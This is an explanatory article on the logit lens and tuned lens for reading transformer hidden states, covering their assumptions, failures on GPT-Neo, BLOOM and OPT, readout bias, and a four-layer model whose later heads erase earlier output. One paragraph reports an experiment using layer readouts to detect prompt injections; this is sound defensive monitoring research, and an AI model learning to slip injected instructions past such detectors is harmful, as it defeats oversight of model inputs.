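# Limits of the logit lens

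## How the logit lens works and what it assumes

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and convert the result into a prediction of the next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final conversion to the numbers an intermediate layer produces, which gives a ranked list of words for that layer. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Through the layers, the top word changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet".

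The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens under that name in 2020. It is appealing largely because it needs no training, uses only the model's own parts, and outputs plain words. Sometimes it fails obviously and the list of words is gibberish. It is more misleading when the list looks sensible but the confident top word has little to do with what the layer holds. When this happens depends on a few assumptions built into the method, and explaining them requires some basic facts about transformers.

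### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model looks up a vector for each token, 1,600 numbers long in the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and every layer then changes that vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Ten tokens passing through 48 layers produce 480 hidden states, and the lens can decode any of them.

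A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what the layer computes from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads what earlier layers wrote to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

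The update has two parts. A small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. An attention head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the residual stream at another. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The formula above leaves out that $F_l$ also depends on the hidden states at all earlier positions. A hidden state therefore contributes to the prediction at its own position and, through attention, to the computation at later ones.

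After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both then rescale the entries with learned weights. Next, the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalised state is that token's score, or logit, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

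### Setting the remaining layers to zero

Applying the update rule over and over, from layer $l$ to the end, gives the last hidden state as a sum:

$$h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

The model's output is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$. The logit lens is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

The two expressions are the same except that the lens leaves out every $F$ term. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the method as setting these later updates to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream.

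The lens shows exactly what the model would output if all its remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state. People usually use it to learn what the model has computed by layer $l$. The two can differ because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, zero is a somewhat arbitrary substitute for the missing updates. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector to every hidden state, the model may rely on that vector as a constant, and a state without it is unlike anything the unembedding step normally receives.

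Implementations of the logit lens differ in how they apply normalisation. nostalgebraist took each layer's output after layer normalisation but before the learned weights. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reads at two places in each layer, before attention and before the MLP, applying the normalisation for each. Dividing a vector by a positive number scales all the logits by the same factor, so it changes the probabilities but not the order of the words. The learned weights can also change the order.

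### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the lens to the 1.558-billion-parameter GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, and the distribution often came close to the final one long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut" the readout had "oreceptor" on top before it settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175" it offered "million" and ended on a comma, although the text continued with "billion". Even where the middle layers had the wrong word first, the word that the model would finally choose had usually risen to near the top.

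The input tokens, however, almost never appeared. By KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, the readout after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that the model discards its input at once. Commenters objected that KL divergence is not symmetric, and a second set of plots, measured from the input's side, weakened this interpretation. The jump away from the input was smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000.

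One example in the post points to the method's limits. The text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word first only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word in some form to copy it, yet for most of the network the lens did not show it at the position where the model had to predict it.

The post described the lens as a simple and partial way to extract information, one among others. Its author expected the hidden states to contain further information that no list of token scores would reveal. The post labeled its bolder idea, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", as speculation. Its evidence was a set of plots for a handful of passages. A commenter pointed out that a paper on the BERT model had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

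nostalgebraist also asked why the trick works at all, because nothing in the mathematics requires it. Imagine a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotation loses no information, yet multiplying a middle layer's vector by the unembedding matrix would give garbage. Two features of transformers work against such rotations. A layer adds to the stream, so leaving a vector as it is costs nothing, whereas turning $h$ into a rotated $Rh$ means writing the whole difference $Rh - h$. And weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies and not guarantees: on the GPT-Neo models, as nostalgebraist found in 2021, the plain logit lens fails.

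### A model with two words

A model with a two-word vocabulary and two-dimensional hidden states can illustrate the rotation argument. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "Mars", and ignore normalisation. When the model is asked for the fourth planet from the Sun, a middle layer already encodes the answer, "Mars", but as (2, 0). The logit lens would therefore decode that layer as "red". The later layers add (−2, 2), giving a final state of (0, 2), which decodes as "Mars".

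At the middle layer, the logit lens computes a logit of 2 for "red" and 0 for "Mars", so the softmax gives "red" a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. In the finished state the logits are reversed, and the model outputs "Mars" with a probability of 88%. (LayerNorm without learned weights would leave both figures at 88%, and RMSNorm would lower both to 80%.) The model had the right answer both in the middle layer and at the end, so only the lens's readout was wrong. The probability doesn't reveal this error, because it is the same for the wrong readout as for the correct output.

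Suppose a second prompt has the answer "red", which the middle layer stores as (0, −2). The later layers rotate this vector by 90 degrees, as they do for the first prompt, taking (x, y) to (−y, x) and therefore (0, −2) to (2, 0). Applied to the middle layer, the lens computes 0 for "red" and −2 for "Mars", so it again returns "red" at 88%. This answer is correct, but only because the lens returns "red" for both prompts. Someone who tested the lens only on the second prompt would not see the error it makes on the first.

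### Three claims that go by the name of linearity

Discussions of the lens often appeal to "linearity". The word covers three different claims, and they can fail separately.

The logit lens assumes that all layers share the same coordinates, so a concept at layer $l$ must already lie along the direction that $W_U$ reads at the end. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain that this need not be true, because each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. They also treat the logit lens as a special case of the Jacobian lens, a newer method that first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix estimating that state's average effect on the final hidden state. In the logit lens, this matrix is the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged.

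Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It would not change the lens's output either, because $W_U$ would rotate too. Rotations that differ between layers do distort the lens's output. According to work cited in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), training singles out particular coordinate axes, but this doesn't help much, because the same axis may carry different content at layer 10 and layer 40.

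A weaker claim is that some fixed affine map (a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$) converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. Shared coordinates are the special case where this map is the identity. In the two-word model, a lens that applied the quarter turn before decoding would read both prompts correctly. An offset alone would not be enough. For example, adding (−2, 2) to every middle state corrects the "Mars" prompt but moves the "red" state to (−2, 0), which decodes as "Mars". The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues trains both a matrix and an offset for each layer to match the model's final output.

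Even the weaker claim can fail. For example, the middle layer might store "Mars" as (2, 0) in some contexts and (−2, 0) in others, and store "red" as (0, 0). Later layers can decode both words correctly because they are nonlinear and can in effect take an absolute value, but an affine map cannot. Under any affine map, the margin of "Mars" over "red" at (0, 0) is the average of the margins at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so if "Mars" scores higher than "red" at both of those points, it also scores higher at (0, 0).

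Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more when more layers separate them. They call the underlying change in how layers represent the same information representational drift. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that in 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, the directions of a set of concepts turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted without using those concepts, accounted for the change with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.76 for assuming no change. This favours an affine relation over shared coordinates, at least between neighbouring layers.

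But the same experiments show that rotation does not explain how the model reaches its answer. Over layers 8 to 11, the best-fitting rotation captured only 0.38 of the change, and most of the final state was newly written content. Under the logit lens, the eventual output token became the top prediction and stayed there from layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and in 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. These results come from five small models, the only ones of nine that trained successfully, so the exact figures may not hold for large models.

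The remaining claim is that each concept corresponds to one direction, and that a hidden state is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. It is supported by evidence that simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in hidden states, and that adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour in a targeted way. But some representations rely on nonlinear transformations, and some concepts are spread over several interacting subspaces. The hypothesis also applies only within a single layer, so the logit lens could fail even on a model that satisfied it perfectly at every layer, if the model used different directions for the same concept in different layers.

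Adding up strengths also causes a problem of its own, even with shared coordinates. If a hidden state is a sum of directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, then the logit of a token with unembedding vector $u$ (normalisation aside) is

$$u \cdot h = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(u \cdot \phi_i)$$

Every concept in the state contributes to every token's logit. Models probably hold more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, a concept of strength 10 that has nothing to do with colour, but whose direction overlaps with that of "red" by 0.3, adds 3 to the logit of "red". "Red" then ranks above "Mars", which is present along its own direction with strength 2 and gets a logit of 2.

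### One token, and the next one

The logit lens also assumes that whatever the hidden state contains has a name and that the name fits into one token, because the readout consists of vocabulary entries. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If the lens shows only "photo", readers can't tell whether the state concerns photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way. A model can also use concepts for which people have no word. Lincroft and colleagues saw a related limit in practice when thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the lens on their own prompts. It worked best when the text had a single predictable token as its continuation.

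The lens also assumes that the content concerns the next token at the same position, since the rows of $W_U$ are used to predict that token. Much of what a model stores has other uses. A later layer may use it in a further step of the calculation, or attention may retrieve it for a later word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that attention heads can recover information many layers after a layer wrote it at an earlier position. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding vectors mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers. Content that is almost perpendicular to the unembedding vectors barely changes any logit.

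Oskin argues that models have a reason to keep content there. Attention averages vectors from many positions, and if those vectors carried next-word predictions, the averaging would mix one position's prediction into another's. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention moves by 10 degrees toward the output directions. This damaged next-token prediction 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and at 20 degrees the ratio was 84. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without mixing, the ratios were only 1.05 at 10 degrees and 1.14 at 20. At 40 degrees with mixing, the ratio fell to 16, because a rotation that large does harm in any direction. If larger models work the same way, training will tend to make the content that attention moves between positions hard to see with the logit lens.

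A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. A word at the top of the list is better evidence, but what it shows is limited. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite it, and Barez and colleagues add that a decoded token shows at most what one can recover from a hidden state, not what the model does with it. To find out what the model does with it, one has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

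## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, where the readout fails

GPT-2 was an easy case for the logit lens. Within two years, other groups had released open models with a similar design: GPT-Neo from EleutherAI, OPT from Meta, and the multilingual model BLOOM. These models predicted text well, but applying the lens to their intermediate layers often produced nonsense or a word other than the model's final prediction.

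### Keeping the last layer

nostalgebraist found the first of these failures. A note added to *interpreting GPT* in May 2021 announced a second notebook, which ran the lens on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and an older model called CTRL. The notebook also tried a different decoding step, which according to the note helped dramatically with some models. As Belrose and colleagues describe it, the repaired lens keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers before it:

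$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)))$$

This should help if the last layer does much of the conversion of the hidden state into the coordinates that $W_U$ reads. But the last layer normally receives $h_{L-1}$, so it was not trained on states from, say, layer 10. It also does its own computation, so a sensible word in the readout may come partly from that layer rather than entirely from the state being inspected.

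Keeping the last layer only partly repaired the readout. Belrose and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, using an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They found nothing interpretable before layer 21, so about two thirds of the network remained unreadable. This result comes from one passage, so the exact layer is only a rough guide.

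### Input words in place of predictions

The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters. In more than half of their layers, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read, which would be "the" for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions, so its confidence did not indicate the failure.

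In GPT-2, by contrast, input tokens almost never ranked near the top. The difference probably depends on what the first layers do with the token's embedding, the vector that starts the residual stream. The embedding stays in the stream unless some layer removes it. If the model also uses its embedding matrix as its unembedding matrix, the embedding of "the" is also the row of $W_U$ that scores "the", and a vector tends to have a large dot product with itself. But GPT-2 shares its matrix too, so sharing can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2's first layer must move the state away from the embedding.

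In these two models, the readout is arguably correct about the hidden state, which does contain the input token. But the assumption that this content concerns the next token is wrong, and a reader cannot tell a leftover input token from a prediction.

### Measuring the bias of a readout

A readout can also look sensible on each text and still favour the same words on all of them. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, they took the probability that the model's final output gives it and averaged this over all positions in a large body of text. The result, $p(v)$, is how common the model expects the token to be overall. They did the same with the lens at layer $l$ to get $q_l(v)$. If the lens is unbiased, the two averages agree for every token. The bias is the KL divergence between them:

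$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits, again with the last layer kept. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens's average probability for a typical word in the model's output was too low by a factor of about 16 to 32. Belrose and colleagues computed the same quantity between the final outputs of two models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, and found 0.0068 bits, a factor of 1.005. The average word probabilities of these two models therefore match far more closely than those of the lens and GPT-Neo itself, despite the 75-fold difference in size.

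For a sense of scale, suppose the two-word model's final output, averaged over many prompts, gives "red" and "Mars" 50% each, while the lens at some layer gives "Mars" an average of only 0.1%. The bias of that layer is then about 4 bits.

The bias matters because people tend to read the layers as a belief that the model revises. On this reading, the middle layers favour one word, and later layers add evidence that shifts the prediction. A rational belief can shift, but not in a predictable direction. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% today, and fully expects to put it at 50% tomorrow, should already be saying 50%. Today's probability has to equal the expected value of tomorrow's. If the lens at layer $l$ showed a belief of this kind, its probability for "Mars" would equal the average final probability across all prompts that lead to the same state. Averaging over all prompts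 would then give $q_l(v) = p(v)$, which a large bias rules out.

Belrose and colleagues explain this in terms of betting. Anyone who knows which words the lens underrates can bet on them at the lens's odds and expect to profit. In the example, a ticket that pays a dollar if the next word is "Mars" would cost a tenth of a cent and be worth 50 cents on average, if the model's final probabilities are about right. The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the particular prompt.

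When a word's probability rises through the layers of GPT-Neo, the only cause may be that the bias is shrinking. The probability of "Mars" would rise from 0.1% to 50% on the average prompt whether or not anything in the text pointed to Mars. To learn something about a single prompt, one would have to compare the rise on that prompt with the average rise.

Two experiments that don't use a lens support the idea that the layers refine a prediction step by step. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any single layer except the first barely hurt the model's predictions. They also compared each layer's update with the direction that would lower the prediction error fastest. At every layer, the update leaned slightly that way at least 95% of the time, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. The model may well be refining a prediction that the logit lens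 decodes badly.

However, a low bias does not guarantee a good lens. A lens that always returned the average distribution $p(v)$, regardless of the hidden state, would have zero bias.

### Why the coordinates do not match

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to several properties of hidden states. The simplest is that the updates the lens sets to zero have a nonzero average, so every readout lacks a constant that the unembedding step relies on. The remedy is to add a learned constant vector $b_l$ to the state before decoding.

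A second problem comes from a few dimensions whose values vary far more than the others. Earlier research named them "rogue dimensions" and showed that removing one can drastically damage a model. They are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two. An entry of size 100 in such a dimension adds 100 times the matching entry of each unembedding vector to that token's logit, so the same tokens gain whenever the entry is large. The large entry also increases the number by which the normalisation divides, which shrinks the rest of the state. If the last layer has no such entry, or has it in a different dimension, these effects do not reflect the model's prediction.

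Even with the rogue dimensions out of the way, hidden states change their overall shape with depth. Belrose and colleagues described this shape by the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together across many tokens. To compare the matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers, they multiplied matching entries, added up the products, and divided by the sizes of the two matrices:

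$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

The measure is 1 when the two matrices are proportional, and it doesn't depend on the magnitude of the hidden states. In Pythia 12B, two rogue dimensions dominated the comparison. After removing them, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew, which is the evidence for representational drift. The covariance at the final layer often differed sharply even from the covariance at the layers just before it. That would explain why keeping the last layer helped with GPT-Neo, since the lens then doesn't skip the most abrupt change.

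Covariance is only indirect evidence. If a layer flipped the sign of every entry in every hidden state, its covariance matrix would stay the same, but the order of the words in the readout would reverse. A more direct test is to check whether a decoder fitted to one layer still works on another. Belrose and colleagues ran this test with the tuned lens, which has a separate learned map for each layer. They applied the map trained on one layer to the states of another and measured how much the prediction error rose, which they call the transfer penalty.

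In Pythia 12B, the penalty for using one layer's decoder on another was small between neighbouring layers and grew with distance. Across pairs of layers, the penalty had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so decoders generally transferred worst between layers whose covariances differed most. A decoder trained on a layer with rogue dimensions did worse on a layer without them than the other way round, presumably because it had come to depend on them.

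### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both the missing average update and the drift by combining the offset $b_l$ with a learned matrix $A_l$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_l$ equal to the identity and $b_l$ equal to zero, and leaves the model itself unchanged. For each layer, training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. Written out for one position, with $p$ for the final distribution and $q$ for the lens's, the loss is

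$$\sum_v p(v)\log p(v) - \sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the lens, so training can improve only the second, by raising the lens's probability for the tokens the model ends up favouring.

Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's own output rather than the next word in the text, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. If GPT-Neo is about to make a mistake, a well-trained lens should show that mistake before the final layer.

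Reusing $W_U$ keeps the lens small. For the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 dimensions, $A_l$ has 2.56 million entries, whereas a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that separate unembedding matrices took longer to train and often ended up worse. They trained their maps for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards. Even so, one full matrix per layer requires substantial resources in large models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which surveys the linear lenses published so far, replaces it with a less resource-intensive map that starts from the identity and learns only a correction.

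The tuned lens predicted the next word better than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tried, up to 20 billion parameters, and had much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also gave readable predictions in the layers of GPT-Neo where the repaired logit lens had not. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did better both with and without the last layer, so its advantage doesn't come only from making up for the loss of that layer.

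In some uses, the choice of lens changes the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues tested whether questions that a model takes longer to learn during training also need more layers to answer. For each question, they compared the layer after which the top answer stopped changing with the training step after which Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing. On a task of judging whether two questions have the same meaning, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Using only the logit lens, a researcher would have concluded that harder questions settle in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks, but on one test of textual entailment, the logit lens reached 0.347 and the tuned lens 0.156.

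Another experiment used the layer-by-layer readouts to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input. It fitted two outlier detectors to the readouts of normal prompts only, then tested whether they could pick out the attacked ones. With one of the detectors, the score on a set of yes/no questions was 1.00 for the tuned lens and 0.61 for the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. But a method that decoded no words, and only measured how unusual the hidden state was at a single middle layer, also scored 1.00. The tuned lens beat that method on only one of nine tasks. The experiment shows that the tuned lens loses less information than the logit lens, but gives little reason to decode words when detecting prompt injections.

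A trained lens might predict the output from features that the model itself doesn't use, a worry that doesn't arise with the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the tuned lens. They then ablated each direction in the running model, replacing the state's component along it with the average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effect on the lens and the effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model. Even so, the words in the readout may not describe the computation in progress, because the lens may predict the likely output without showing the steps that lead to it.

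### What the learned offset does in early layers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) raise a more basic objection to the early layers of the tuned lens. They compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and its readout was the closest of the three to that output at every depth. They then asked where this advantage came from.

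The logit lens scores each token with its row of $W_U$, and the tuned lens with its row of $W_U A_l$. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the two rows for the same token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so $A_l$ changed them little. Yet the two lenses produced very different distributions and almost never ranked the same token first. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's offset $b_l$, the difference between the distributions fell to nearly zero.

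In these layers, the tuned lens is in effect a logit lens plus a constant vector that is the same for every text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from this that the lens ignores its input there. That is slightly too strong, since the hidden state still enters the formula. But the tuned lens extracts nothing from the state that the logit lens doesn't, and its improvement over the logit lens comes from the constant.

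The training loss makes such an outcome likely wherever a layer holds little that an affine map can decode. Suppose the lens could extract nothing from the hidden state and had to return one fixed distribution $q$. Averaged over all positions, the part of the loss that depends on $q$ is $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$, where $p(v)$ is now the average distribution from the bias measurement. Setting $q(v) = p(v)$ minimizes this, so the lens learns the overall word frequencies. It then scores better than the logit lens, has no bias, and shows common, plausible words, all of which count as successes in the usual comparisons.

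The finding could also be a result of stopping training too early. Under the recipe of Belrose and colleagues, $A_l$ starts at the identity and may stay close to it if training is short. If Anthropic's lens started in the same way, longer training might have let it decode something. The finding also comes from only one model. Still, it means that readable words before layer 21 in the GPT-Neo example are not evidence that those layers contain a prediction, unless the words vary with the text in a way that the offset can't produce.

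The same doubt affects a claim about how models form predictions. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early choices had changed by the last layer. The researchers interpret this as the model starting with statistical guesses, because it has processed little context at that point, and refining them later. With the logit lens, the pattern disappears and most of the early top-ranked tokens are rare.

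An offset in the tuned lens that encodes overall word frequencies would produce much the same result. Gupta and colleagues give three arguments that the frequent words come from the hidden state rather than the lens. They show that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final output does, so it doesn't inflate frequent words. But a lens that always output those average probabilities, whatever the hidden state, would pass that test too. They also point out that training uses the same loss at every layer, while frequent words dominate only in the early ones. However, a lens would default to word frequencies only where it can decode little else, so one would expect this in the early layers.

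Their third argument is an experiment in which they retrained the lens with the contribution of the word "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top word in early layers. This counts against the idea that the loss gives frequent tokens too much weight. It doesn't show whether the offset is responsible, because a full fit to the altered loss should have lowered the probability of "the" whether that probability came from the offset or from the matrix. A more direct check would be to feed the lens an average hidden state in place of the real one and see how much the readout changes.

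Gupta and colleagues have better evidence for the middle layers, because they changed the model's hidden states. They took the hidden state from a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a text and inserted it, at the same layer, into a prompt with a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they did it beyond a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top of its list. The two layers didn't match in Llama 3 8B, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top words.

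### Newer models

GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT are several years old, and few people have a practical reason to read their hidden states, but the lenses are still used on much newer models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for example, applies tuned lenses to Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models. It uses sequences from artificial processes whose true next-token probabilities are known, so the readout can be compared with those probabilities as well as with the model's output.

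*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) may help explain why GPT-Neo was so difficult. It studies models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a practice known as weight tying. In the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has tied weights, even the tuned lens was further from the final output than in Pythia 2.8B, an untied model with the same number of layers, a similar architecture and the same training data. The same contrast appeared between tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, and between the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B. The two Qwen models also differ in size, so the OLMo pair is the cleaner comparison. Tying alone can't be enough to break the logit lens, because GPT-2 also has tied weights and the lens worked well on it. In the Qwen3 models, the tuned lens's error unexpectedly rose again in the final layers, where little computation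 remains and the lens's task should be easiest.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens began to return useful words at about 60% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is close to layer 21 of 32 in GPT-Neo, although the two results come from different tests and the Sonnet lens did not include the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and prefer it to the tuned lens for inspecting a computation in progress.

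Correcting the lens doesn't always make a difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can stand in for closed ones when researchers want to explain an answer, uses the logit lens for its main analysis by layer. A rerun with tuned lenses on 100 yes/no prompts gave no sign that the choice of lens mattered much, though it used a single random seed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a restricted tuned lens on six models. This lens can stretch each dimension and add an offset, but it can't rotate the state. On four of the six models, it made the readouts worse at showing the expected words among the top ten. This is weak evidence against the full tuned lens, because the effects were small and the restricted version can't perform the rotation needed to correct for drift.

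The clearest recent case of readout bias comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which attaches a vision adapter to a language model with 743 billion parameters. The adapter turns patches of an image into vectors the model can process. To test whether a lens can read what a patch shows, the paper uses six photographs of dogs and six of cats. It measures how often "dog" outranks "cat" on the dog patches and subtracts how often it does so on the cat patches. The subtraction removes the bias, so a lens that ranked "dog" above "cat" on every patch would score zero overall, despite looking perfect on the dog photographs.

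Up to about layer 45, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for the cats as well as the dogs. Its corrected score was unstable until about layer 50, with drops to zero near layer 25 and at layers 41 to 43. The Jacobian lens told the animals apart from the first layer on, so the information was already there in a form that the logit lens couldn't decode. But in three smaller Qwen models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens separated the animals only weakly or only in the last layers, and the logit lens did better late in the network.

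## A four-layer model whose later layers erase earlier output

The logit lens can mislead even when every layer stores information along the same directions, because a later layer may remove what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traces this in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and hidden states of 512 numbers. Neel Nanda trained it for interpretability research on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It is small enough for researchers to check every component.

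### Direct logit attribution

The experiments use direct logit attribution, a method closely related to the logit lens. It multiplies the output of a single component, such as an attention head, by the unembedding matrix. If the head adds the vector $c$ to the residual stream, and $u$ is a token's unembedding vector, the head's score for that token is $u \cdot c$, up to the scaling from the final normalisation. Researchers usually interpret the score as how much the head raised or lowered the token's logit.

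The logit lens in effect adds up these scores, starting with the score of the token's embedding $h_0$. Ignoring normalisation again,

$$u \cdot h_l = u \cdot h_0 + \sum_i u \cdot c_i$$

where the sum runs over all components before layer $l$. If a later layer is going to remove one of the $c_i$, the lens counts it anyway. After the last layer the sum is complete and gives the true logit. But the score of a single component can still mislead there, because the removal appears in the score of a different component.

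In the two-word model, suppose an early head writes (3, 0) for a later component to use, and another layer writes the answer "Mars" as (0, 2). Halfway through, the hidden state is (3, 2), and the lens gives "red" a probability of 73%. A later head then writes (−3, 0), and the model outputs "Mars" with a probability of 88%. Direct logit attribution gives the early head a score of 3 for "red" and the later head −3, although together they have no effect on the output.

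### How the later heads remove the output

Elhage and colleagues had suggested a reason for a model to do this. A transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so clearing out old content would make room for new content. To look for such clearing, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$:

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

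This projection ratio takes a head's output as $b$ and a later hidden state as $a$. It is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. The clearest case of erasure was head 2 in layer 0 (layers and heads are numbered from 0). On 300 random training texts, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention step of layer 2.

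Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to the early head. Together, they removed a median of 90.7% of its output. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes wrote more in the opposite direction than the early head had written.

To rule out that the six heads write a fixed vector that happens to point the other way, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the hidden states from which the six heads compute what they write, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the six heads reading the early head's output. The ratio still fell afterwards, which suggests that later components also erase it.

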